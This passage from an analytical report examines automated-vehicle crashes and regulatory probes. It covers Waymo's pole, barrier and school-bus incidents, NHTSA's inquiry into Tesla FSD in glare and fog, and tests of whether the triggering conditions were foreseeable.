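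The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo described the configuration as exceptionally rare. That may well be true, but cars that run the same software can make the same mistake, so one rare object on a busy road can cause several crashes.

### The pole with a low damage score

A robotaxi should not brake hard for a plastic bag, so its software needs to tell which objects are dangerous to hit. Waymo's perception system gave objects a damage score, apparently an estimate of how harmful hitting them would be. In the Phoenix alley, it gave a low score to a wooden utility pole.

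Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be present for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave it a low damage score.
- It was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else near it would have made the car steer away.

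*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), which helps explain the third condition, suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the danger came from pulling over into an area the map showed as safe. According to the fourth condition, a large bin beside the pole might have prevented the crash.

The low score is a performance insufficiency, and the map could not make up for it because the road edge was missing. Neither speed nor sensor range explains this collision. The car was travelling at 8 mph, according to a copy of the crash report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed less than a metre to stop.

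### Gates and chains

The evidence on gates and chains is less specific. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after 22 reports of unexpected driving behaviour, some of which involved collisions with gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions that NHTSA cited and nine more that the company reported later. It attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded.

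A chain across a driveway could be too thin for the sensors to detect reliably. Suppose a lidar's scan lines are 0.1 degrees apart. At 30 metres, the gap between lines is about 5 centimetres, so a chain 3 centimetres thick could fall between two of them. At 15 metres, the gap is 2.6 centimetres, and at least one line should hit the chain. A car travelling at 25 mph and braking at 7 m/s² needs only about 9 metres to stop.

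On these assumed figures, the lidar would register the chain while the car could still brake in time, although perhaps only as a thin row of points that software could discard as noise. Thinness alone therefore does not fully explain the crashes into chains, and it explains those into gates even less well because gates are usually larger. The recall report does not separate failures to detect a barrier from failures to respond to one, so the evidence does not show how many of each occurred.

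Two Waymo recalls in 2026 involved other hazards. On high-speed roads, the cars could slow down for standing water and then drive into it, according to NHTSA (2026). The slowing suggests that the system had detected something. By contrast, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove into freeway construction zones.

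### What a stopped school bus requires

Texas law requires drivers approaching a stopped school bus to stop and stay stopped while it displays its stop signals. The bus has flashing red lights and one or more stop arms, which are signs that swing out from its side. On an undivided road like the one in the January event, oncoming drivers must also stop.

A robotaxi's software has to recognise that a vehicle is a school bus, that it has stopped, that its signals are active and that they apply to the robotaxi's direction of travel. It then has to keep checking until the signals end. A single camera frame can capture a lamp while it is off between flashes, so the software needs to combine several frames. Flashing lights can also disturb detection in other ways at night. A map cannot help much, because the signals move with the bus.

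The rule also conflicts with ordinary road manners. A driver blocking a city bus should usually move out of its way, but one facing a school bus with its signals on should stay put, even if the bus seems to be waiting.

### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car without a safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its entire left side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the car passed close to students getting off on the right, then passed the extended stop arm on the left.

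Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The stop arm could well have been out of view from the right, but that does not explain why the car continued once it reached the left side, where the arm was extended.

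The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to check its buses' stop-arm camera video. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that the bus drivers had reported nothing (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025, about 1.5 a week.

Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes a car that drove past a stopped school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the morning and afternoon school bus hours. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused, and that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

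### Why the cars set off again

Waymo says it had designed its software to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, which is sensible in most traffic. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the way.

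In these cases, the car had detected the bus and had stopped or begun to stop. The first error was in predicting what the bus would do. The second was in planning, because the software could prioritise clearing the way over the duty to remain stopped. That order of priorities, which looks like an insufficiency of specification, was already in the software, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only after the change in prediction.

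This mechanism probably does not explain every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause unless Waymo overlooked some citations. Austin's first violation came in the opening week of school, before the new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any from May occurred before the release existed.

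Lack of time is also an unlikely explanation for a later Austin case. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, a district official wrote in a message quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo had said by then that it had updated all of its cars, and NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked.

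Waymo noted that no collisions had resulted and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But a school bus can hide a child completely, as the Suburban did in Santa Monica. Stopping protects children whom an approaching driver or robotaxi can't yet detect.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 am, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus displayed flashing red lights and extended both of its stop arms. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction, in the left eastbound lane. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this sequence:

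1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

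No crash occurred. The published findings do not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer or how the car's software interpreted the lights and arms at that moment.

The car was uncertain about the bus and initially stopped, which was the safe response. The wrong answer then removed its reason to wait. In Waymo's recall report, by contrast, the car moved to avoid blocking a priority vehicle. Making the software prioritize a school bus's active signals would not have helped if it had accepted that there were none.

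The wording of the prompt may also have mattered, because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was another kind of bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. An agent who could not see the signals clearly might also have chosen "No". Two separate questions, each with a "cannot tell" option, would have given the car more information.

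A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children rather than just keep an empty car waiting a little longer. One safeguard would be to let the car move only if its own sensors and the agent both found the signals off. If each wrongly found them off once in 100 cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since an agent who relies on the car's cameras can be misled by the same poor view.

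This error was partly the robotaxi system's, not just the human agent's. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice, so the driving system is still driving. Waymo had designed the car to request that advice and act on it, so the agent's answer was part of how the system worked.

NHTSA had raised the issue before the event on East Oltorf Street. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria the car or an agent used to decide that the car could proceed. The answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the event. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

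Unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco, the Waymo car in Austin waited for remote advice before it moved. Waiting makes a robotaxi safer only if the remote agent has a clear view, a clear question and enough time to answer it.

The NTSB is also investigating similar events in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It later added an event from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

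### The five other vehicles

Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, and one of them was Waymo's. Four of the other five passed while the Waymo car was stopped, so for part of the event the robotaxi behaved better than the traffic around it. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally when it decided on the December recall.

That comparison is reasonable, but it needs rates. In a December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each vehicle in its fleet had encountered. A fair comparison would also require knowing how often human drivers in Austin encountered a stopped bus and how often they drove past it.

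## What happens when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras?

Low sun, fog and airborne dust can hide a vehicle or a pedestrian from a camera that is working normally. The camera keeps delivering images on time, so the car reports no fault, and software that finds nothing in those images may treat the road as clear. To drive safely in these conditions, a car has to estimate how far ahead it can detect obstacles, and slow down or alert the driver when that distance gets too short. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) fails to do this, after nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

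### How a working camera loses an object

Fog droplets scatter light from an object and also scatter daylight into the camera's view, so distant objects fade into a uniform grey. In even fog, contrast falls by the same proportion with each metre. A common definition of visibility, *V*, is the distance at which a dark object keeps 5 percent of its contrast against the sky. At a distance *d*, the fraction it keeps is 0.05 raised to the power *d*/*V*. If visibility is 100 metres, a dark car keeps 22 percent of its contrast at 50 metres but only 10 percent at 77 metres. Software that needs 10 percent would not detect the car until it was 77 metres away, even though visibility is 100 metres.

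Dust has a similar effect but is often patchy. Wind can blow a dense cloud across a clear road, cutting the camera's useful range from hundreds of metres to tens of metres within seconds.

Light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the glass, which adds haze to the image. Suppose the road behind a pedestrian has a brightness of 1 and the pedestrian has a brightness of 0.5, so the pedestrian is 50% darker than the road. If glare adds 4 to both, the values become 5 and 4.5, and the pedestrian is only 10% darker. If the camera's pixels saturate at 4, it records both as 4, and the pedestrian can't be distinguished from the road. Software can amplify a faint difference in brightness, but it can't recover a difference lost to saturation.

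A broken cable is easy to detect because it interrupts the images, but a missed pedestrian leaves no such sign. Glare and fog usually degrade much of the image, which the software can measure. The bright sky that Tesla blamed for the Williston crash, by contrast, would have hidden mainly one trailer.

### How can a car measure its own view?

Software can estimate visibility by counting saturated pixels, measuring how far ahead it can detect lane lines, recording the distance at which oncoming vehicles first appear, and checking whether tracked objects have suddenly vanished. Each method has limitations. For example, worn paint shortens the distance at which lane lines are detectable even when visibility is good, and an empty desert road has few objects to track.

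These clues also come from the cameras whose images are in doubt. A low sun could cause several safeguards to fail at once: the software that detects objects, the software that checks image quality, and a driver looking into the same sun.

False alarms limit how sensitive a visibility check can be. Suppose visibility is poor in 1 minute out of every 100. A check that catches 95 percent of the poor minutes and raises an alarm in 2 percent of the clear ones produces about two false alarms for every correct one. Drivers would probably learn to ignore it. A stricter threshold might cut false alarms to 0.2 percent of clear minutes but catch only 70 percent of the poor ones. Most alarms would then be correct, but drivers would get no warning in 30 percent of the poor minutes.

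Needless slowing is also risky, especially in fog, where a following driver may notice it late. *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation on 2 July 2026 because of what it called a low demonstrated hazard. The closure is weak evidence for accepting more false alarms, since the investigation was not specifically about poor visibility.

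### What speed is safe?

A car can stop for a stationary obstacle if the distance it covers before braking, plus its braking distance, is no more than the distance at which it detects the obstacle. With speed *v*, delay *t*, deceleration *a* and detection distance *d*, the limit is:

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = *d*, which gives *v* = *a*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*)

If a car detects an obstacle 60 metres away, begins braking 1.5 seconds later and decelerates at 6 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop in time is 6 × (√(2.25 + 20) − 1.5) = 19.3 m/s, or 43 mph. At that speed, it travels 29 metres during the delay and 31 metres while braking. At 65 mph, it would travel 44 metres during the delay, leaving only 16 metres for braking, and would hit the obstacle at about 57 mph.

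If the car relies on the driver to notice the obstacle and brake, the delay could be 2.5 seconds, and the safe speed drops to 35 mph. A tired driver could take longer. In 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations office, wrote to Tesla that a planned feature might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

A speed rule also depends on an accurate visibility estimate. If the software in this example estimated the detection distance at 100 metres, it would allow 60 mph. If it then first detected an obstacle at 60 metres, the car would hit it at about 49 mph.

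Handing control back to the driver also takes time. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asked for the time between these steps: the obscured area coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert, and the system switching off. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres every second.

When its cameras are obscured, a car without a driver can only slow down or stop. Tesla's guide for emergency crews on the Cybercab, its robotaxi, lists moderate rain, fog or snow among the car's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. To stay within the "moderate" limit, the car must be able to measure how dense the fog is.

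### NHTSA's inquiry into Full Self-Driving

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after identifying four crashes in which Teslas using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It found them in the reports that a standing order requires companies to file on crashes involving driving automation. The cars were a 2021 Model Y and three Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The Verge (2024) reported that the Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

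NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), shows that the inquiry had grown.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | About 2.4 million | 3,203,754 (estimate) |
| Crashes counted | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents to analyse |
| Casualties | 1 death, 1 other crash with a reported injury | 1 death, 1 injury |
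| Main question | Does FSD detect and respond properly to poor visibility? | Does FSD detect that its view is degraded and warn the driver in time? |

The 2026 notices describe the conditions only in general terms, such as glare and "airborne obscurants". They don't list the condition for each crash, so they don't show whether the Rimrock crash happened in glare, fog or dust.

NHTSA wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD also lost track of or never detected a vehicle ahead in its path.

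A car that never detects the vehicle ahead keeps its chosen speed, while one that detects the vehicle and then loses track of it might accelerate, as the Tesla in Culver City did when the vehicle it was following changed lanes. The notices do not state whether any of these cars sped up.

The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance Teslas drive with FSD on in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility.

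### Why the question changed

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01*, sent early in the investigation, focused on whether FSD could detect and respond appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, the agency had defined the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

The second question is easier to turn into a requirement. Every camera loses objects in dense enough fog, so missing a car at some distance is not necessarily a defect, but continuing at full speed without a warning is harder to defend, whatever the sensor's limit. FSD also depends on the driver to step in, and NHTSA noted in its July letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had inhibited the system, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

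These crashes therefore probably involved two performance insufficiencies. The cameras and detection software missed the hazard, and the check on image quality did not detect the degradation in time. With a better check, the car could slow down before reaching the hazard, although the hazard would be no easier to detect.

NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions the car cannot compensate for. For example, it notes that wipers may compensate for ordinary rain, headlights for darkness, and exposure adjustments for some light sources. It is therefore unclear whether low sun counts, because a camera can correct for some glare but not for saturated pixels.

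NHTSA is also examining the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asked what studies or tests supported these changes. A driver watching the road, as they should in fog, can easily miss a silent message.

### Tesla's response

Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. Based on its own analysis, Tesla said the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and the updated version.

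Tesla has been more confident in public. In a companion notice closing the first phase, NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call in which the company described "direct photon counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed image. If so, it could preserve faint differences that image processing would discard, but it could not restore saturated pixels or contrast that fog had removed before the light reached the lens.

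NHTSA has also asked Tesla whether 15 public statements are accurate, including its claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Webtekno's *Tesla, Riskli Anları 25 Kat Daha İyi Yöneten FSD v15 Güncellemesini Yayınladı* reports that Tesla promises more natural speed control in bad weather in its release notes for FSD v15. A speed that feels natural may still be too fast for the car to stop in time.

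Much of what Tesla has told NHTSA is not public. One entire response is confidential, according to the agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers material on 22 incidents, and a second request (2026) covers material on eight.

### Cameras alone, or radar and lidar too?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that people drive using only their eyesight, so cars should be able to drive using only cameras. KQED reports that he has called lidar a "fool's errand", while nearly all other developers of autonomous vehicles add radar and lidar to their cameras. His argument is about what cameras could achieve in principle, but drivers also slow down, lower the sun visor or pull over when they cannot see, and NHTSA's inquiry concerns those responses.

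He also argues that ordinary radar makes the combined system worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he wrote that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". This argument has some support, because requiring radar and camera to agree can prevent braking. But developers choose that rule, and they could instead use radar mainly when the image is poor and have the car slow down if the radar detects something the camera does not.

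Radar and lidar would not help equally in every condition:

| Sensor | Low sun | Fog and dust |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Loses contrast or saturates | Range shrinks |
| Lidar | Usually copes, because it supplies its own light | Range shrinks, and particles can cause false echoes |
| Radar | Unaffected | Little affected |

Radar works better than lidar in fog because its wavelength is longer. A typical car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so most of the signal passes through. Lidar uses near-infrared light, which droplets scatter much as they scatter visible light. Adding lidar would therefore help most in glare, and adding radar in fog and dust.

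Musk conceded in the same messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek says it did exist then and is now common. Neither the quoted messages nor Electrek's article includes test results. Electrek also infers from the title of an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", that the company had found a safety gap in its camera-only system. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of that system's limits, but the contents are not public, and the title alone is poor evidence of what Tesla found.

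A fair comparison would test the same car with and without radar in fog of the same measured density, and record the distance at which it first detected an obstacle and how often it braked unnecessarily. NHTSA has asked Tesla for part of this data, the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. That answer was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight other questions, including the one about "Radar Saves Us".

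## Which conditions were foreseeable before the crashes?

Published research, an owner's manual or the developer's own files had documented the triggering condition before most of the crashes and incidents described so far. The clearest case is the trailer at Delray Beach, because a Tesla had already driven under a trailer at Williston. The cases hardest to call foreseeable are the pedestrian whom another car threw into a Cruise robotaxi's lane and the pickup being towed at an angle, since no earlier record of either condition has been found.

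### Five tests

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 calls an event "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. This includes uncommon events and events the developer never thought of. Because the definition sets no minimum rate, it could cover almost anything that has ever happened on a road. Five narrower tests help to separate the cases, ordered from weakest to strongest by how hard it would be for a developer to claim ignorance.

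1. Common: the condition is ordinary on the roads where the system drives.
2. Published: researchers or a public body had described it.
3. Known limit: the industry had acknowledged that the technology handles it badly, for example in a manual.
4. Own record: it appears in the developer's own documents or test driving.
5. Earlier crash: it had already contributed to a crash of a similar system.

A rare condition can meet a strong test of foreseeability without meeting the weakest one. Every test requires evidence of what people knew before the crash. Later testimony about that knowledge counts, but it is weaker evidence than a document from the time.

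### Crossing trailers and the Banner case

In September 2007, an industry partnership began an NHTSA-sponsored project to develop tests for emergency braking. In its final report, from September 2011, the partnership confirmed that such systems worked in rear-end collisions. It also built a test in which a target crossed the car's path from the side. No system responded reliably, whatever its sensors or settings. According to the report, a target was usually "recognized very late or not at all prior to impact".

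The 2011 report, as NHTSA quotes it, gives two main reasons: crossing traffic is hard to predict, and a car that brakes for it may also brake when there is no danger. The engineers did not expect braking for crossing traffic to reach the market soon. In March 2016, two months before Williston, 20 manufacturers promised to make emergency braking standard, and the official statement claimed benefits only for rear-end crashes. Crossing trailers were therefore a known limit of the technology before the first driver died.

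By March 2019, these conditions met the strongest test of foreseeability. A lawsuit by the family of Jeremy Banner, the driver killed at Delray Beach, produced some of the best public evidence of what a developer knew.

Before using Autosteer for the first time, Banner had to accept a message saying that Tesla had designed it for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and "no cross-traffic", according to Judge Kuntz's appeal court opinion in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025). Tesla cited the message to show that it had warned him, but the message also shows that Tesla had foreseen cross-traffic as a condition Autosteer was not designed for.

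Tesla's engineers were more explicit under oath. In 2021, Chris Payne testified that the company knew there could be cross traffic, but that Autopilot at the time "was not designed to detect that". According to Government Technology's *Engineers*, several engineers also testified that Tesla had made no changes to account for crossing traffic between the two crashes. They testified two years after Banner's death, and their testimony is public mainly through excerpts in court filings, but they had little reason to exaggerate a fact that hurt their employer.

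In November 2023, trial judge Reid Scott allowed the family to seek punitive damages. He found "reasonable evidence" that Elon Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that his ruling focused on cross traffic. Fox Business' *Judge finds Elon Musk, Tesla likely knew about potentially deadly Autopilot defect* reports that he also let Banner's widow argue that the manual and the on-screen agreement were inadequate warnings. He left it to a jury to decide whether the claims were true.

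The appeal court reversed the ruling on punitive damages in February 2025. It found nothing in the record to show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its features "were likely to cause death or great bodily injury". Florida allows punitive damages only for negligence as serious as manslaughter, a higher bar than gross negligence. The court's finding does not contradict the engineers, because a company can know that its system does not detect crossing trucks without knowing that the system is likely to kill someone.

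The court added that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and "that did not exist". The 2011 study supports this on braking. The court's reasoning is weaker against another of Scott's grounds, that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to limited-access highways without cross traffic. In January 2020, the NTSB wrote that Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road a car was on.

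A July 2025 court filing disclosed that Tesla had settled the case on confidential terms (Claims Journal, 2025), so no jury weighed the engineers' testimony. In the Key Largo case, a federal judge sent the claims to trial (Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*), and the jury awarded punitive damages. Two courts in the same state reached opposite results on the same product, so punitive damages awards are a poor guide to what was foreseeable.

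### Warnings in manuals

Manufacturers' warnings show which conditions a company thought its system might handle badly. Tesla's manual for the Model 3 said that cruise control could not detect all objects, especially above 50 mph. Even earlier, in January 2017, NHTSA had publicly mentioned the trouble with unusual vehicle shapes that Tesla later described to the NTSB. This was a year before a Tesla hit the fire truck in Culver City.

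In 2021, NHTSA published a list of Tesla crashes at emergency scenes, so stopped vehicles met the strongest test of foreseeability by the time of the two fatal Ford crashes in 2024. Ford's decision to have cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at highway speed was also evidence that the condition was foreseeable.

In the manual that NHTSA quoted in 2017, Tesla also told drivers not to use Autosteer in construction zones. The Xiaomi crash at a roadworks diversion happened eight years later. Tesla's warning was public and came from a leading competitor with the same kind of system, but it does not show what Xiaomi's engineers knew.

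Tesla also excluded bad weather with poor visibility from Autopilot's published operating conditions, according to the NTSB's 2020 report on Delray Beach. The software Tesla introduced in 2021 to detect obscured cameras is stronger evidence, because it shows that the company had recognised the problem two years before the fatal crash in Rimrock.

A warning is limited evidence that a condition was foreseeable, because a cautious legal department may list every condition it can think of. "Cannot detect all objects" is true of any sensor, so it is much less informative than "No cross-traffic", which identifies a particular weakness.

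### The driver who had noticed

The Mountain View driver had told his family that Autopilot steered towards the barrier at that fork, according to documents from the NTSB's investigation. The car's data from two earlier mornings support his account. This is good evidence that the failure could recur, but weak evidence of what Tesla knew, because a complaint to relatives does not reach engineers and a developer learns nothing from data stored in a car until someone examines them.

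The better evidence about Tesla is a software update it released nine days before the crash, partly to improve how its cars recognised faded markings. The company had evidently identified worn lines as a general weakness, but nothing published so far shows that it knew about this particular fork.

### How often did Uber's cars meet someone crossing?

Before the Tempe crash, Uber had trained its staff to watch for jaywalkers. Trainees practised scanning for them, and the course used motorised dummies as stand-ins for pedestrians. In interviews, operators said they encountered jaywalkers while supervising the cars. The NTSB describes these encounters as routine in its factual chapter but occasional in its analysis. However, the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk.

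The site also suggested that people crossed there. Four signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and a decorative brick pattern between the signs looked like a path. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet (116 metres) to the north and 2,700 feet (823 metres) to the south. Uber's detailed map of the route included signs.

Pedestrian counts and crossing time give a rough idea of how often the cars could have met someone in the road. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours along about 500 feet of North Mill Avenue. The road is 51 feet wide at the crash site, so a person walking at 4 feet per second takes about 13 seconds to cross.

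If all 66 pedestrians crossed, one at a time, somebody would be in the road for 66 × 13 = 858 seconds a day, or 1 percent of the day's 86,400 seconds. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so they would have met a person crossing about 500 times. If only a tenth of the pedestrians crossed, the number would fall to about 50.

The count is the weakest part of this estimate. It covers a single Tuesday, three months after the crash, and includes pedestrians who did not cross. A nearby musical event probably inflated it, and the NTSB thought the usual number could be considerably smaller. The publicity about Herzberg's death may also have changed where people walked.

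The calculation also assumes that the cars passed at random times. Uber's operators worked in shifts, and the number of pedestrians varies by hour. The cars would have met more people than estimated if the shifts coincided with busy hours, and fewer if most test drives took place when the street was empty.

Even large errors would not change the conclusion much. The fleet would have had a 50 percent chance of never meeting anyone only if people crossed that stretch as rarely as about once every 11 days. The stretch was also less than 1 percent of an 11.2-mile route, and Uber tested on four other routes in the area.

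Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, but no test car hit a pedestrian in any of them. The road between the overpass and the next junction had no recorded pedestrian casualties in ten years. The conditions in Tempe were therefore foreseeable from the developer's own record rather than from an earlier crash.

Uber clearly expected people to cross midblock, but no published document shows that it expected its software to keep changing the label of a person pushing a bicycle.

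### The hard cases

The Cruise crash in San Francisco involved two conditions that were not equally foreseeable. The first, a pedestrian thrown from the next lane, required one vehicle to hit her and a second to be close behind. Both events are ordinary in a city, so the combination has a credible rate and fits the ISO definition. But the combination is uncommon, and none of the earlier cases resembles it.

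The second condition, a person lying against or under the car, was easier to anticipate. The NTSB's 2019 report on the Tempe crash says that the impact pushed Herzberg under the car, which carried her along, and that she came to rest 75 feet (23 metres) away. The condition did not cause that crash, so it does not meet the strongest test. But the report was a published example, four years old, of a pedestrian ending up under an automated vehicle that had hit her. Designers of software that decides whether a car should move after a collision could have used it.

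Whether the towed pickup in Phoenix was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes the condition. The exact arrangement is very rare, but a vehicle moving in a direction it doesn't point is less rare, because cars also skid on ice and slide after collisions. Developers could have tested the general case without imagining a tow truck. The second Waymo car hit the pickup minutes after the first, so the second crash meets the strongest test of foreseeability only technically, because nobody had time to learn from the first.

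Stopped vehicles were a known problem by 2018, but PaniCar first reported in 2024 that flashing emergency lights could disturb a detector. All 16 Tesla crashes that NHTSA studied had happened by then.

The hidden child in Santa Monica is a more familiar hazard. The NTSB's Tempe report gives "an initially obscured pedestrian darting in front" as an example of a sudden hazard for an automated vehicle.

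The table lists the strongest test that each case meets on public evidence, so later disclosures could move a case to a stronger one. It omits the Katy and Key Largo crashes, where the drivers reportedly had a foot on the accelerator.

| Case | Condition | Affected step | Strongest test met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Trailer crossing from the side | Detection or classification | Known limit (2011 study) |
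| Culver City, January 2018 | Fire truck revealed when the lead vehicle moved away | Detection | Known limit (NHTSA, 2017) |
| Tempe, March 2018 | Person pushing a bicycle midblock | Classification, path prediction | Own record (operator training) |
| Mountain View, March 2018 | Worn line at a fork | Lane detection | Own record (software update) |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Trailer crossing from the side | Detection, tracking | Earlier crash (Williston) |
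| Later Tesla crashes at emergency scenes, to 2022 | Stopped vehicle, perhaps flashing lights | Detection | Earlier crash (Culver City) for the vehicle, none for the lights |
| Cruise and bus, March 2023 | Front section of the bus hidden | Path prediction | Common |
| Cruise and fire truck, August 2023 | Truck behind buildings, then in the oncoming lane | Detection, path prediction | Common |
| Cruise and pedestrian, October 2023 | Pedestrian thrown from the next lane | Planning, tracking | None |
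| The same crash, after impact | Person low against the car | Tracking | Published (Tempe report) |
| Rimrock, November 2023 | Glare, fog or dust | Detection, image check | Own record (2021 software) |
| Waymo and pickup, December 2023 | Pickup on tow at an angle | Path prediction | None before the first collision |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 | Stopped car at highway speed | Detection, cruise control design | Earlier crash (Teslas) |
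| Waymo and pole, May 2024 | Pole inside the edge of an alley | Damage score | Common |
| Waymo, gates and chains, 2022 to 2024 | Thin or movable barrier | Detection or response | Earlier crash, after the first |
| Tongling, 2025 | Lane closed for roadworks | Detection | Known limit (Tesla's manual) |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Bus with its stop signals on | Path prediction, planning | Common |
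| Austin, 12 January 2026 | The same, with a wrong remote answer | Remote assistance | Own record (December recall) |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Child hidden by a stopped vehicle | Planning | Published (Tempe report) |
| Waymo, closed ramps, April 2026 | Ramp closure signs | Sign recognition | Known limit (Tesla's manual) |
| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | Standing water | Response | Common |

### The objection from hindsight

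People who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in a 1975 experiment in which people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Readers who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about a third. Those who were told that the British had won, but had to answer as if they did not know, put it at more than half.

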